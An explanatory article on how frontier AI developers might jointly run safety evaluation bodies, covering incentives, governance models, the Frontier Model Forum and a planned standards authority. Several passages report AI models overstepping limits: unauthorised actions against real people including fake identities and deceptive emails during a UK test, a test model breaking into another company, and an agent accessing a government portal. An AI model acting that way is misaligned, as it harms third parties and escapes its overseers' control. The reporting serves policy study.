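# Leading shared safety evaluation bodies among frontier AI developers

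## What a shared evaluation body is and why its leadership matters

A shared evaluation body is an organisation or standing arrangement through which several AI companies test models together or set common rules for testing them. Its members are frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These companies compete for customers and for a small pool of researchers, but since 2023 they have also been looking for ways to test models jointly.

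Whoever defines "frontier" AI also decides which developers belong to a shared evaluation body, but it is unclear where the frontier begins. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the Australian government's description of frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability" and notes that it came with no specific threshold. In summer 2026, American officials drew up a framework for reviewing models before release. It reportedly covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Restricting the framework to closed-source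 models leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, including Chinese ones that come close to the best American systems.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, or whether its safeguards hold. One exercise can produce evidence on more than one of these questions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran cybersecurity evaluations with internet access on and key safety classifiers off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The cybersecurity test therefore also produced evidence about what the models do without being asked. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, though the institute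 added that all 19 stemmed from a few connected behaviours. A shared body has to settle dozens of questions such as whether to count actions or behaviours, and the answer to this one changes how two competitors compare.

### Five jobs

The least demanding job such a body can do is pass information between its members. Felstead argues that sharing incidents and near-misses lets developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes. In August 2026, for example, Meta disclosed that a model under test had reached the internet through a contractor's misconfiguration and broken into another company's systems. According to Nolan, the contractor called it the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that the large developers support, has had an information-sharing arrangement since March 2025, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration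 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how it works.

Writing standards is more demanding, because members have to agree on what a test must include and what counts as passing it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to do this. Its planned tasks include setting standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

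Running the tests is another separate job, and it requires access to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other some access in 2025, and each ran its own tests on the other's models. The SAFA working group has not decided whether the new body should do any testing, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. Some in the group doubt that the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the resources to keep up, and want to add to its tests.

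A body can also certify auditors instead of examining developers itself, which means deciding which outside firms are fit to examine them. Stan includes this in the plans for SAFA.

The last step is punishing breaches, for example with a fine or expulsion. Stan notes that the planners have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 imposes no penalties, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

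Each of these jobs should be considered separately when deciding who should lead. A chair on friendly terms with every member may be well suited to running a confidential exchange of incident reports, but may be a poor choice for deciding whether to expel a member. Felstead's list of ways to collaborate also includes jointly building models as tools for safety evaluation, which would be part of the testing job, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, which goes beyond evaluation.

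### How members are unequal

Members may be far from equal though each has one seat and one vote. They differ in at least five ways, and each difference can skew a joint decision even when everyone follows the rules.

Testing for rare behaviour takes a lot of computing power because the same task must be run many times, and an AI agent may need hours for each run. When members decide how many runs a valid test requires, a company with large data centres can propose a thousand and afford to run them. A smaller company would then have to fall short of the standard or ask a rival for machines. Felstead suggests pooling computing resources for safety work, partly because it would support smaller labs. If members instead choose a low number, the test will miss rare failures and everybody will pass.

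Developers also use models internally that they have not released. Nolan describes this internal use as a blind spot in many governance proposals, and links an unreleased OpenAI model to the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. A company with a stronger model in-house can roughly predict what the next generation will be able to do. When the body debates a danger threshold, that company can back a figure it already knows its next product will meet. It can also argue that the rules should cover only models that are ready for launch, which would exempt its most capable system for months. That argument is plausible because officials under the American review framework reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early versions.

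Having more expert staff helps a company mostly by letting it write the first draft. A company with a large evaluation team can send someone to every working group with a prepared text modeled on its in-house tests. A company with two such specialists misses half the meetings and sends comments on the rest. The result can favor the larger team's approach even if everyone acts in good faith, because people write tests for the dangers they have studied. An official in the room may be no better able to object. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has enough technical expertise and funding to examine the newest systems properly, though insiders at companies that want to set the standards themselves are not neutral judges of that.

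A company can also gain influence through funding, which is less visible than extra votes. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If a company of that size pays, for example, 40 per cent of a small non-profit's budget, it doesn't need extra votes. Mentioning in passing that it is reviewing next year's contribution could be enough to make the staff drop a test the company dislikes.

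The last advantage is access to government, which may be the hardest to correct from inside the body. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the review framework in August 2026, and the administration does not plan to publish it. A member who was there can tell the others that the White House will never accept a given proposal, and the others cannot check. Access also lets a company bypass the body. A draft executive order for a joint public-private regulator stalled in 2026. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan blames too little support inside the administration. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the matter was decided outside a meeting of developers.

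### What research on collaborative governance offers

Public administration researchers have spent decades studying a similar arrangement, which they call collaborative governance. In it, unequal parties who often distrust each other try to reach decisions together, though most of them are free to leave. Participedia's *Collaborative Governance* (2010) describes a typical case that began near Las Vegas in the 1980s, when the desert tortoise became a protected species and building stopped on land that developers wanted. The developers and local governments sued and lost, then agreed on a habitat plan with environmental groups.

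This reference draws on the model in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008), which defines collaborative governance in six parts. A public agency starts the forum; people from outside government take part; those people share in the decision rather than only advising on it; the forum is formally organised and meets as a group; it aims for consensus, even if it doesn't always reach it; and its subject is public policy or public management.

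Ansell and Gash collected 137 cases from journals in many fields and at first hoped to analyze them statistically. They couldn't, because authors used different words for the same things and many hadn't recorded the information needed for a comparison. Instead, they used a method they call successive approximation. They built a first model from 32 studies, chosen because many were prominent theoretical works. They then drew 30 more at random, checked the model against them and revised it, and did the same with a third batch of 33. By then they disagreed about how some parts of the model fitted together, and they used the last 42 cases to settle it.

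Four broad variables came out of this.

- Starting conditions are what the parties bring with them: their differences in power, resources and knowledge, their reasons for taking part, and their history of conflict or cooperation.
- Institutional design means the ground rules, including who may join, how open the proceedings are, and whether the parties have another forum to go to.
- Leadership covers the work of bringing people to the table, keeping them there and looking after the process.
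- The collaborative process is the core of the model, and the other three variables feed into it or form its setting. Ansell and Gash draw it as a cycle. Talking face to face helps to build trust, trust makes commitment possible, and the parties come to a common understanding of the problem. A modest early result, a "small win", then gives them a reason to carry on. For AI developers a small win might be a single test that everyone agrees to run in the same way.

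One of the starting conditions is inequality between the parties. If some lack the organisation, status or resources to take part on an equal footing, stronger ones can manipulate the process. In Ontario, the provincial government tried to make policy on job training and workplace safety collaboratively, but firms undid the attempt by using "informal channels" to reach senior officials. Ansell and Gash also cite cases in which participants lacked the expertise for highly technical discussions, or the time to attend them. They conclude that a forum with serious imbalances can still work, but needs a deliberate strategy for strengthening its weaker members. They also conclude that leadership matters more where power is uneven, incentives are weak and past antagonism is high. Power, at least, is uneven among frontier developers.

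The evidence for the model is weaker than 137 cases might suggest. Very few of the studies examined whether the resulting policy worked. Most measured whether people negotiated in good faith, reached consensus and felt satisfied with the process, and Ansell and Gash say they could not tell whether collaboration works better than other ways of governing. A set of AI companies could score well on all of those measures and still agree on a useless test. The sample leans towards disputes over natural resources, and towards the United States because the search covered only literature in English. Ansell and Gash also used each batch of cases both to test the model and to revise it, so no untouched cases remained for a final check, and a few studies appear in more than one batch. They offer the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

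Speed is another concern. Ansell and Gash warn that building consensus takes time and probably does not suit agencies that must decide quickly. David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart.

The biggest gap is that the model's definition requires a public agency to start the forum, and no agency started the FMF or is starting SAFA. Participedia quotes a looser 2015 definition by Emerson and Nabatchi, which covers work across the public, private and civic spheres and does not specify who must begin it, but it too concerns public policy. Applying the model to an industry body is therefore an analogy. It probably holds best for what happens among participants, such as how distrust builds up or how a weaker party gets sidelined,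 and less well where the outcome depended on the agency. In many of the cases, an agency kept the final say and could still decide if talks broke down. An industry body with no government role has nobody who can do that. When its members deadlock, or the strongest pressures the rest, its only safeguards are the chair and the rules members agreed on beforehand.

### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

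In July 2023 the White House announced the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the FMF. The FMF announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop the review framework for frontier models, which leading companies accepted at a White House meeting on 4 August. ETV Bharat reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body in July and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are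 working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made the plan for SAFA public on 24 September. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate for mandatory protections, including independent evaluation. That month, several governments also joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere in a France-led declaration on sharing information about serious incidents (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). On 3 December the accord's signatories met administration officials and agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal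 controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

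## Checking whether the companies have reason to join and stay

No law requires a developer to join a shared evaluation body, and a member can leave when it likes. Before inviting anyone, a convener needs to estimate what each company would gain by joining and by leaving later.

### Why companies test too little on their own

Careful testing takes staff and computing power, and it delays the product, which may be the biggest drawback if a rival releases first. Fewer accidents and lawsuits partly make up for this, but much of the benefit goes to others. If a test stops an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, the hospital benefits, and so do rival developers, because the break-in might have led to stricter rules for all of them.

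*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by taking less. Drug makers also hurry to market, but the paper argues that they don't keep lowering their safety standards to compete because customers, courts and regulators penalize them for unsafe products. Those pressures are probably weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, many harms fall on people who never bought it, and no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

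Askell and colleagues reduce the choice to four payoffs. A company gets *a* if it and its rival both take care, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it believes the rival will take care with probability *p*, then taking care is rational when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

A convener can try to change any of these terms. Letting members see one another's test results raises *p*, because they no longer have to guess. The convener can lower *c* by withholding some results from companies that don't test.

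The formula leaves out a good deal. Real companies choose how much to test, they can fall short without meaning to, and others may not be able to tell whether they kept an agreement. Askell and colleagues also assume at least a moderate advantage in being first, which they admit may not exist in AI. Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly than when they do so once, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Very fast progress could undo that if one developer expects to pull so far ahead that retaliation won't matter.

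### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three companies can each run one safety test at a cost of 3. The largest company has the most customers and the most to lose, so every test, whoever runs it, cuts that company's expected losses by 4, compared with 1 for each of the two smaller companies.

| Arrangement | Largest company's net gain | Each smaller company's net gain |
|---|---|---|
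| Only the largest tests | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| All three test, each at its own cost | 12 − 3 = 9 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| All three test and split the cost 6, 1.5 and 1.5 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |

Without any agreement, the largest company tests alone and the other two benefit for free. If every company has to pay for its own testing, the smaller companies gain nothing by joining, whereas they would gain 1 by staying out. Sharing the cost unequally fixes this. Askell and colleagues make the general point that when cooperation creates more total value but would leave one party worse off, a deal is more likely if the parties can redistribute the gains.

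Getting the smaller companies to stay is harder. If one leaves and the other two companies keep testing, the leaver contributes nothing and gains 2, more than the 1.5 it gains by staying. If its exit breaks up the arrangement and only the largest company keeps testing, it gains just 1. It should therefore stay only if it thinks the chance of a break-up is more than one half.

Unfortunately, if one small company leaves, the largest company has good reason to prevent a break-up. It could offer to pay 5 of the remaining cost of 6, which would leave it with 8 − 5 = 3, better than testing alone. The other small company would pay 1 and gain 1, no worse than before. Both small companies can work this out, so each would like to be the one that leaves.

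One remedy is to give members something that outsiders don't get. If outsiders received only half the benefit of each test, the company that leaves would gain 1 rather than 2 and would do better to stay. For AI developers, this might mean early access to new tests, or detailed accounts of how another company's safeguards failed. But withholding safety findings from outsiders leaves their models more dangerous. The unequal split also has a drawback, because paying 6 of the 9 gives the largest company influence over the body.

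### What two recent models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while safety research stays at 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value.

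Gan assumes that, at full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then calculates from the model that a common rule, set to maximise the three companies' joint payoff, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6 per cent.

The gap arises because a racing company demands much more safety in return for a delay. Under the common rule, one more month is worth waiting for if it lowers the cumulative hazard by *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. A racing company waits only if the month lowers the hazard by

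*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The term *Nr*, which comes to 0.75 per cent, appears because each company counts only one third of the danger it adds. The contest for the prize adds about 7.5 percentage points, bringing the total to roughly 8.3 per cent, 33 times what the common rule requires.

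The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on the order in which Gan removes the two incentives. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the three figures are 69, 20 and 44 per cent. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other, so no single percentage describes how much of the problem is due to competition.

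In Gan's model, if one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the risk reduction it would get if the rule bound everyone. If all three companies raise safety research to 25 per cent of their computing power, they also race harder, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, arguing that its audits could lower risk but that each company would still gain as much from hurrying. The same would hold for a shared body that tests models but doesn't limit how fast companies develop them.

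The figures describe a scenario and shouldn't be used as forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The ideal common rule would cut that share to 0.06 per cent, which no company is likely to accept. Because the model fixes safety effort in advance, it also can't show whether companies would agree to test more.

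Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more favorable view of competition by studying a different kind of harm. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, each firm negotiates a fee and adds its own safety training, and then the firms compete for customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is harmed.

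Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, since a firm with fewer accidents takes business from the rest. But the provider may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its safety work creates. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates separately. Tsoy assumes a single provider and similar firms, and leaves out catastrophic risk.

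Together, the models suggest that a convener should ask which harms the body will test for. Companies have reason to test for faults that paying customers notice, even without a joint body. They have much less reason to test for rare disasters and harm to people who aren't their customers. A shared body could add most by testing for these, but its members will also be least willing to pay for that work.

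### Conditions at the outset

Ansell and Gash's four propositions on starting conditions include the need, noted earlier, to strengthen weaker members. Three of the strongest developers are planning SAFA. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside its first round of evaluations, though its standards could cover them later if their models cross a threshold. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. A small developer in this position has a reason to join early, before others write the threshold, but only if it gets a real say in the drafting.

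Another proposition is that when parties can pursue their goals alone in another venue, collaboration will work only if they believe they depend heavily on one another. AI developers do have another venue, the White House accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces the accord to a state dinner in September, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about it. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that he discussed AI regulation there with the Speaker of the House, then circulated a draft among other executives, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to bring companies on board. The companies signed it five days after the plan for SAFA became public. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*,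 and that overlaps with SAFA's main job. Whatever Zuckerberg intended, Meta now has a forum that it helped to design.

The accord doesn't cover everyone either. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft, a founder of the FMF, attended the meeting but didn't sign. A company can therefore belong to one forum, several or none.

There is also good evidence that developers depend on one another. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed failures to contain their models. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. Piper Alderman points out that the Australian government published the findings of its review into that incident on the same day in November that it announced it would regulate all frontier developers. One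 company's accident seems to have helped bring about new rules for all of them. Still, Ansell and Gash's condition is about what the parties perceive, and a chief executive who thinks each company can manage its own safety doesn't perceive much dependence.

The proposition on exclusivity follows from this. If parties will cooperate only while the forum is the only place to get a decision, its sponsors must first persuade courts, legislators and executives to honor its decisions. In the Nevada tortoise case, the court closed the developers' other route by refusing to lift the emergency protection. Nobody can close every route for AI companies. Tam, in *United States*, lists a California law in effect since January 2026, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028, and several bills in Congress.

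These laws could still help a convener. A developer can't escape them by leaving an industry body, and it would have a strong reason to stay if regulators accepted the body's tests as evidence of compliance. 李 reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. That is some encouragement, but it falls well short of a promise to honor the result, and a convener should seek such a promise before the first meeting.

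The remaining proposition is that collaboration between parties with a history of antagonism will probably fail unless they depend heavily on one another or someone takes active steps to repair trust. PYMNTS, the outlet that carries Tam's article, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had named a lawyer to lead its defence in an antitrust trial involving Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Yet Thomas (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours. Musk also proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. Rivals in court can evidently agree on safety in public, though doing so commits them to much less than handing over a model would.

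Close ties within a small group can be a problem too. Ansell and Gash mention a survey of environmental groups in the San Francisco Bay Area in which close-knit cliques were less likely to favor working with a wider set of parties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may find it easier to finish SAFA's rules by themselves and invite others afterwards, which would give the others less reason to join.

Timing also affects the incentive to join. Ansell and Gash cite the management scholar Barbara Gray, who argued that parties who believe their power is rising are unlikely to bind themselves. This fits Meta fairly well, since it launched a new AI agent called Muse in September 2026 and had just shown its influence at the White House. It fits the planners of SAFA less well, since they are hardly in decline. A likely explanation is that a rising company avoids rules written by others but may welcome rules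 it writes itself. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, voiced a similar suspicion, warning that AI companies seeking both new regulation and antitrust exemptions could look like they were "moat digging".

### The case for staying out

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so any developer that neglects alignment will fall behind. He also argued that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. A developer can also act without waiting for others, as Meta did when it delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas, and Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg wanted a larger and more diverse range of them.

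Huang spoke at a conference the same day. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang said a company should pause if it finds that a product is unsafe, and should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. According to ETV Bharat, he sees safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so it has an interest in developers not slowing down, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

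Both men were mainly answering a call to slow down, not a call to test jointly. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg also rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. But two weeks later, he and Huang signed an accord that includes external auditors and regular meetings on standards, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". They seem to accept common practices as long as each company controls its own checks.

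The argument from customers is right about part of the problem, and Tsoy's model supports that part. But customers mostly punish an agent for failing them, and an agent that finishes its task by breaking into someone else's system may leave its user satisfied. Liability should cover some of these cases, if the victim discovers what happened, can prove who caused it and sues a company able to pay.

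Meta's delay of Muse is evidence that a company will sometimes accept the disadvantages of caution alone. It doesn't show that the delay was long enough, and outsiders can't compare what Meta checked with what its rivals check. Amodei, speaking at the same conference as Huang, said that when one company has an accident, the others should examine their own record, even though it is tempting to attack that company. They can do that properly only if the company tells them what went wrong, which is a reason to have at least a channel for sharing incidents.

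Zuckerberg's wish for many evaluators is a harder objection to answer. If every member relied on one body's tests, they would all miss the dangers those tests missed. A shared body could avoid this by agreeing on what a test must cover and letting several organisations run it, so the objection applies more to having a single tester than to cooperation.

Other critics think voluntary arrangements are too weak, and their criticism applies to SAFA as much as to Meta. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the computer scientist Robin Jia doubts that it is wise to trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, says that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risks. If he is right, much of the danger would remain even if companies had good incentives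 to join.

### Signs that the incentives are too weak

A convener can't see the companies' payoffs, but can watch how they behave before and during the first talks. Several kinds of behavior should cause concern:

- **A company takes the same question elsewhere.** It discusses a testing threshold with the group while asking officials for a different one. Ansell and Gash call this venue shopping and warn that it easily undercuts a collaborative process.
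- **It promises only what it already does.** AP notes that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps, or had committed to them earlier. Such promises cost nothing, so they reveal nothing about how much a company wants the body to work.
- **It sends people who can't commit it to anything.** Parties lose interest when they think their input is ceremonial. One person involved with the FMF told The Information, in 李's account, that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies as a way of responding to public worry.
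- **It wants to join after its next release.** This may be an honest scheduling problem the first time. If it happens again, the company probably expects to be in a stronger position later.
- **The largest company insists on equal payments.** In the worked example, equal payments leave the smaller companies worse off than if they had never joined.
- **Nobody can name what a member would lose by leaving.** If outsiders get the same findings at no cost, membership depends on goodwill, which may not survive the first failed test.

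If one or two of these signs appear, the convener can still change the terms, for example by shifting costs to the largest company or reserving some findings for members. If most of them appear, it is probably better to start with a confidential exchange of incident reports, which requires less of each company than a body that judges models. A simple way to find out how willing the companies are is to ask each one, before the founding meeting, to help pay for one joint test with a fixed date. A company that refuses is unlikely to accept a bad result on a product it is about to launch.

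## Choosing the form, the members and the funding

Companies that are willing to cooperate still have to decide who will run the arrangement. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) compares ways to run a network, which it defines as three or more legally separate organisations that work towards a common goal as well as their own. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need such a structure when they tested each other's models in 2025, because two companies can settle everything directly, which is harder with three companies and much harder with ten.

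### Three ways to run a network

In the simplest form, the members govern the body together. Their representatives meet, make every decision and divide the work among themselves, with no separate office. Members have roughly equal power over joint decisions, even if some are much larger than others. Investment banks that jointly arrange financing for a single deal often work this way.

Alternatively, one member can lead, coordinating the main activities and decisions. It may pay the running costs itself, collect contributions or look for outside grants. This is common where one large manufacturer buys from many small suppliers, or where most patients in a local health network pass through the same hospital.

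Members, or sometimes governments, can also set up a separate organisation whose only job is to run the network. Provan and Kenis call this a network administrative organisation. It can be a single coordinator, or an office with a director, staff and a board on which some or all members sit. Unlike a lead member, it doesn't do the same work as the members.

Provan and Kenis argue that the best choice depends on four conditions:

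| Who governs | Trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for joint skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members together | Most members trust one another | Few | High | Low |
| One lead member | Little trust overall, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate organisation | Moderately widespread | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

The trust column describes how trust is distributed as well as how strong it is. Under a lead member, each company needs to trust only the leader. A separate organisation requires more trust among the members, because they have to supervise its staff together. "Joint skills" are abilities the network needs as a whole, such as checking the quality of shared work, resolving conflicts and dealing with regulators.

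Provan and Kenis suggest that members govern together best when there are fewer than six to eight of them. They draw this from research on small groups and say that no exact figure is correct. Size matters because any two members can fall out, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of members. Three members form 3 pairs, six form 15 and ten form 45.

Provan and Kenis built these propositions from earlier studies and their own observations, but didn't test them. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a later review of empirical papers that cite their article, finds that researchers have widely adopted the vocabulary but that the theory needs more testing before it can guide practice. Many of the original examples come from health and social services, where members rarely hold secrets as valuable as an unreleased AI model. The four conditions are therefore more useful as a list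 of things to consider than as a formula for choosing a form.

### Applying the conditions to AI developers

A group of three developers, such as the one planning SAFA, is small enough to govern itself. The limit is about six, the number of companies in the FMF, so ten is too many.

Trust among developers is uneven. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic trust each other enough to plan a body together, but OpenAI and the founder of xAI are opponents in court. Each company that joins the original group probably weakens trust within it, since it adds several new relationships at once.

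The developers also share only some goals. All of them want to avoid a disaster that would bring harsh regulation, but they disagree about how fast to move and whether anyone outside a company should control its safety checks. Provan and Kenis note that competition between similar organisations can make them reluctant to share information, so having similar businesses doesn't necessarily make it easier to agree.

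The skills and resources a shared body needs depend on its job. Passing on incident reports takes a secure channel and someone to maintain it. Joint testing takes much more, including secure access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and staff who can tell whether a worrying result comes from a dangerous model or a faulty test.

A lead member is a poor choice for most of this work. Several developers have the resources to lead, but the leader would see its rivals' unreleased models or choose their tests, and no developer's rivals trust it enough for that. A company could still lead on a narrow technical task where the others can inspect the result, such as maintaining shared testing software.

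Three developers that only exchange incident reports could therefore govern themselves. If they want to test models together, or if the group grows beyond about six, a separate organisation fits better. But a group that includes both Anthropic and Meta may lack the moderately high agreement that a separate organisation needs. Provan and Kenis predict that the fewer of a form's conditions a network meets, the more likely it is to fail, break up or change its form. A convener in this position can limit the organisation to the tests that everyone already accepts.

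A separate organisation also has drawbacks. Its staff save time by doing the routine work, but members may come to see it as a bureaucracy. It also needs support from both its members and the public, and Provan and Kenis expect it to attend to them one at a time, often only after a crisis. For example, an evaluation body might spend its first two years winning over developers by keeping every result confidential. If a model it had tested then caused a serious accident, outsiders would have little reason to trust the body.

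### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a separate organisation controlled by its members. Its *Our mission* describes it as a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for trade associations, and states that it provides public benefits and doesn't lobby. Executive director Chris Meserole leads the FMF, and an operating board of company representatives oversees it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four of them work in policy or public affairs. Such a board can probably judge whether the companies and governments will accept a document, but it would need technical advice to judge whether a test is valid.

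The founders of the Frontier Model Forum originally planned to include outsiders. In their 2023 launch announcement, which Anthropic published, they promised an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy. A year later the Forum was still promising one, with leaders from across the AI field. In its current description of its governance, the Forum mentions only the director and the operating board, so everyone it names as overseeing the director works for a member company.

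To join, a company must meet three criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out:

- It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a record of safety work. This means publicly acknowledging the risks of frontier models, publishing its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and supporting outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also have a review process that can delay or suspend a model's release.
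- It must take part in the FMF's activities and commit to funding its safety work for at least three years.

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the FMF.

The FMF has a small budget, funded by membership fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure would be $500,000 per company if all six paid equally. In those years, between 55 and 61 per cent of its spending went on programmes and most of the rest on administration.

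The separate AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. The founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with about $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the FMF took over the fund. As a result, a body that developers control now manages money meant partly for independent tests of their models.

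Most of the FMF's own work is written guidance. Its workstreams cover biological and cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks companies use to manage severe risks. Frontier Model Forum pages from 2026 add nuclear risks. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* included 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. They include a taxonomy of biological safety tests, a brief on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards, and a report on third-party assessments. The FMF also comments on government proposals and testified before a US House subcommittee in June 2026.

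None of these publications reports a test of a named member's model, and the membership criteria mention no penalty for a company that stops meeting them. The FMF passes on information and helps to develop standards, the two least demanding of the five jobs that a shared evaluation body can do. It pays others to build tests but leaves it to each company to use them.

### The plan for SAFA

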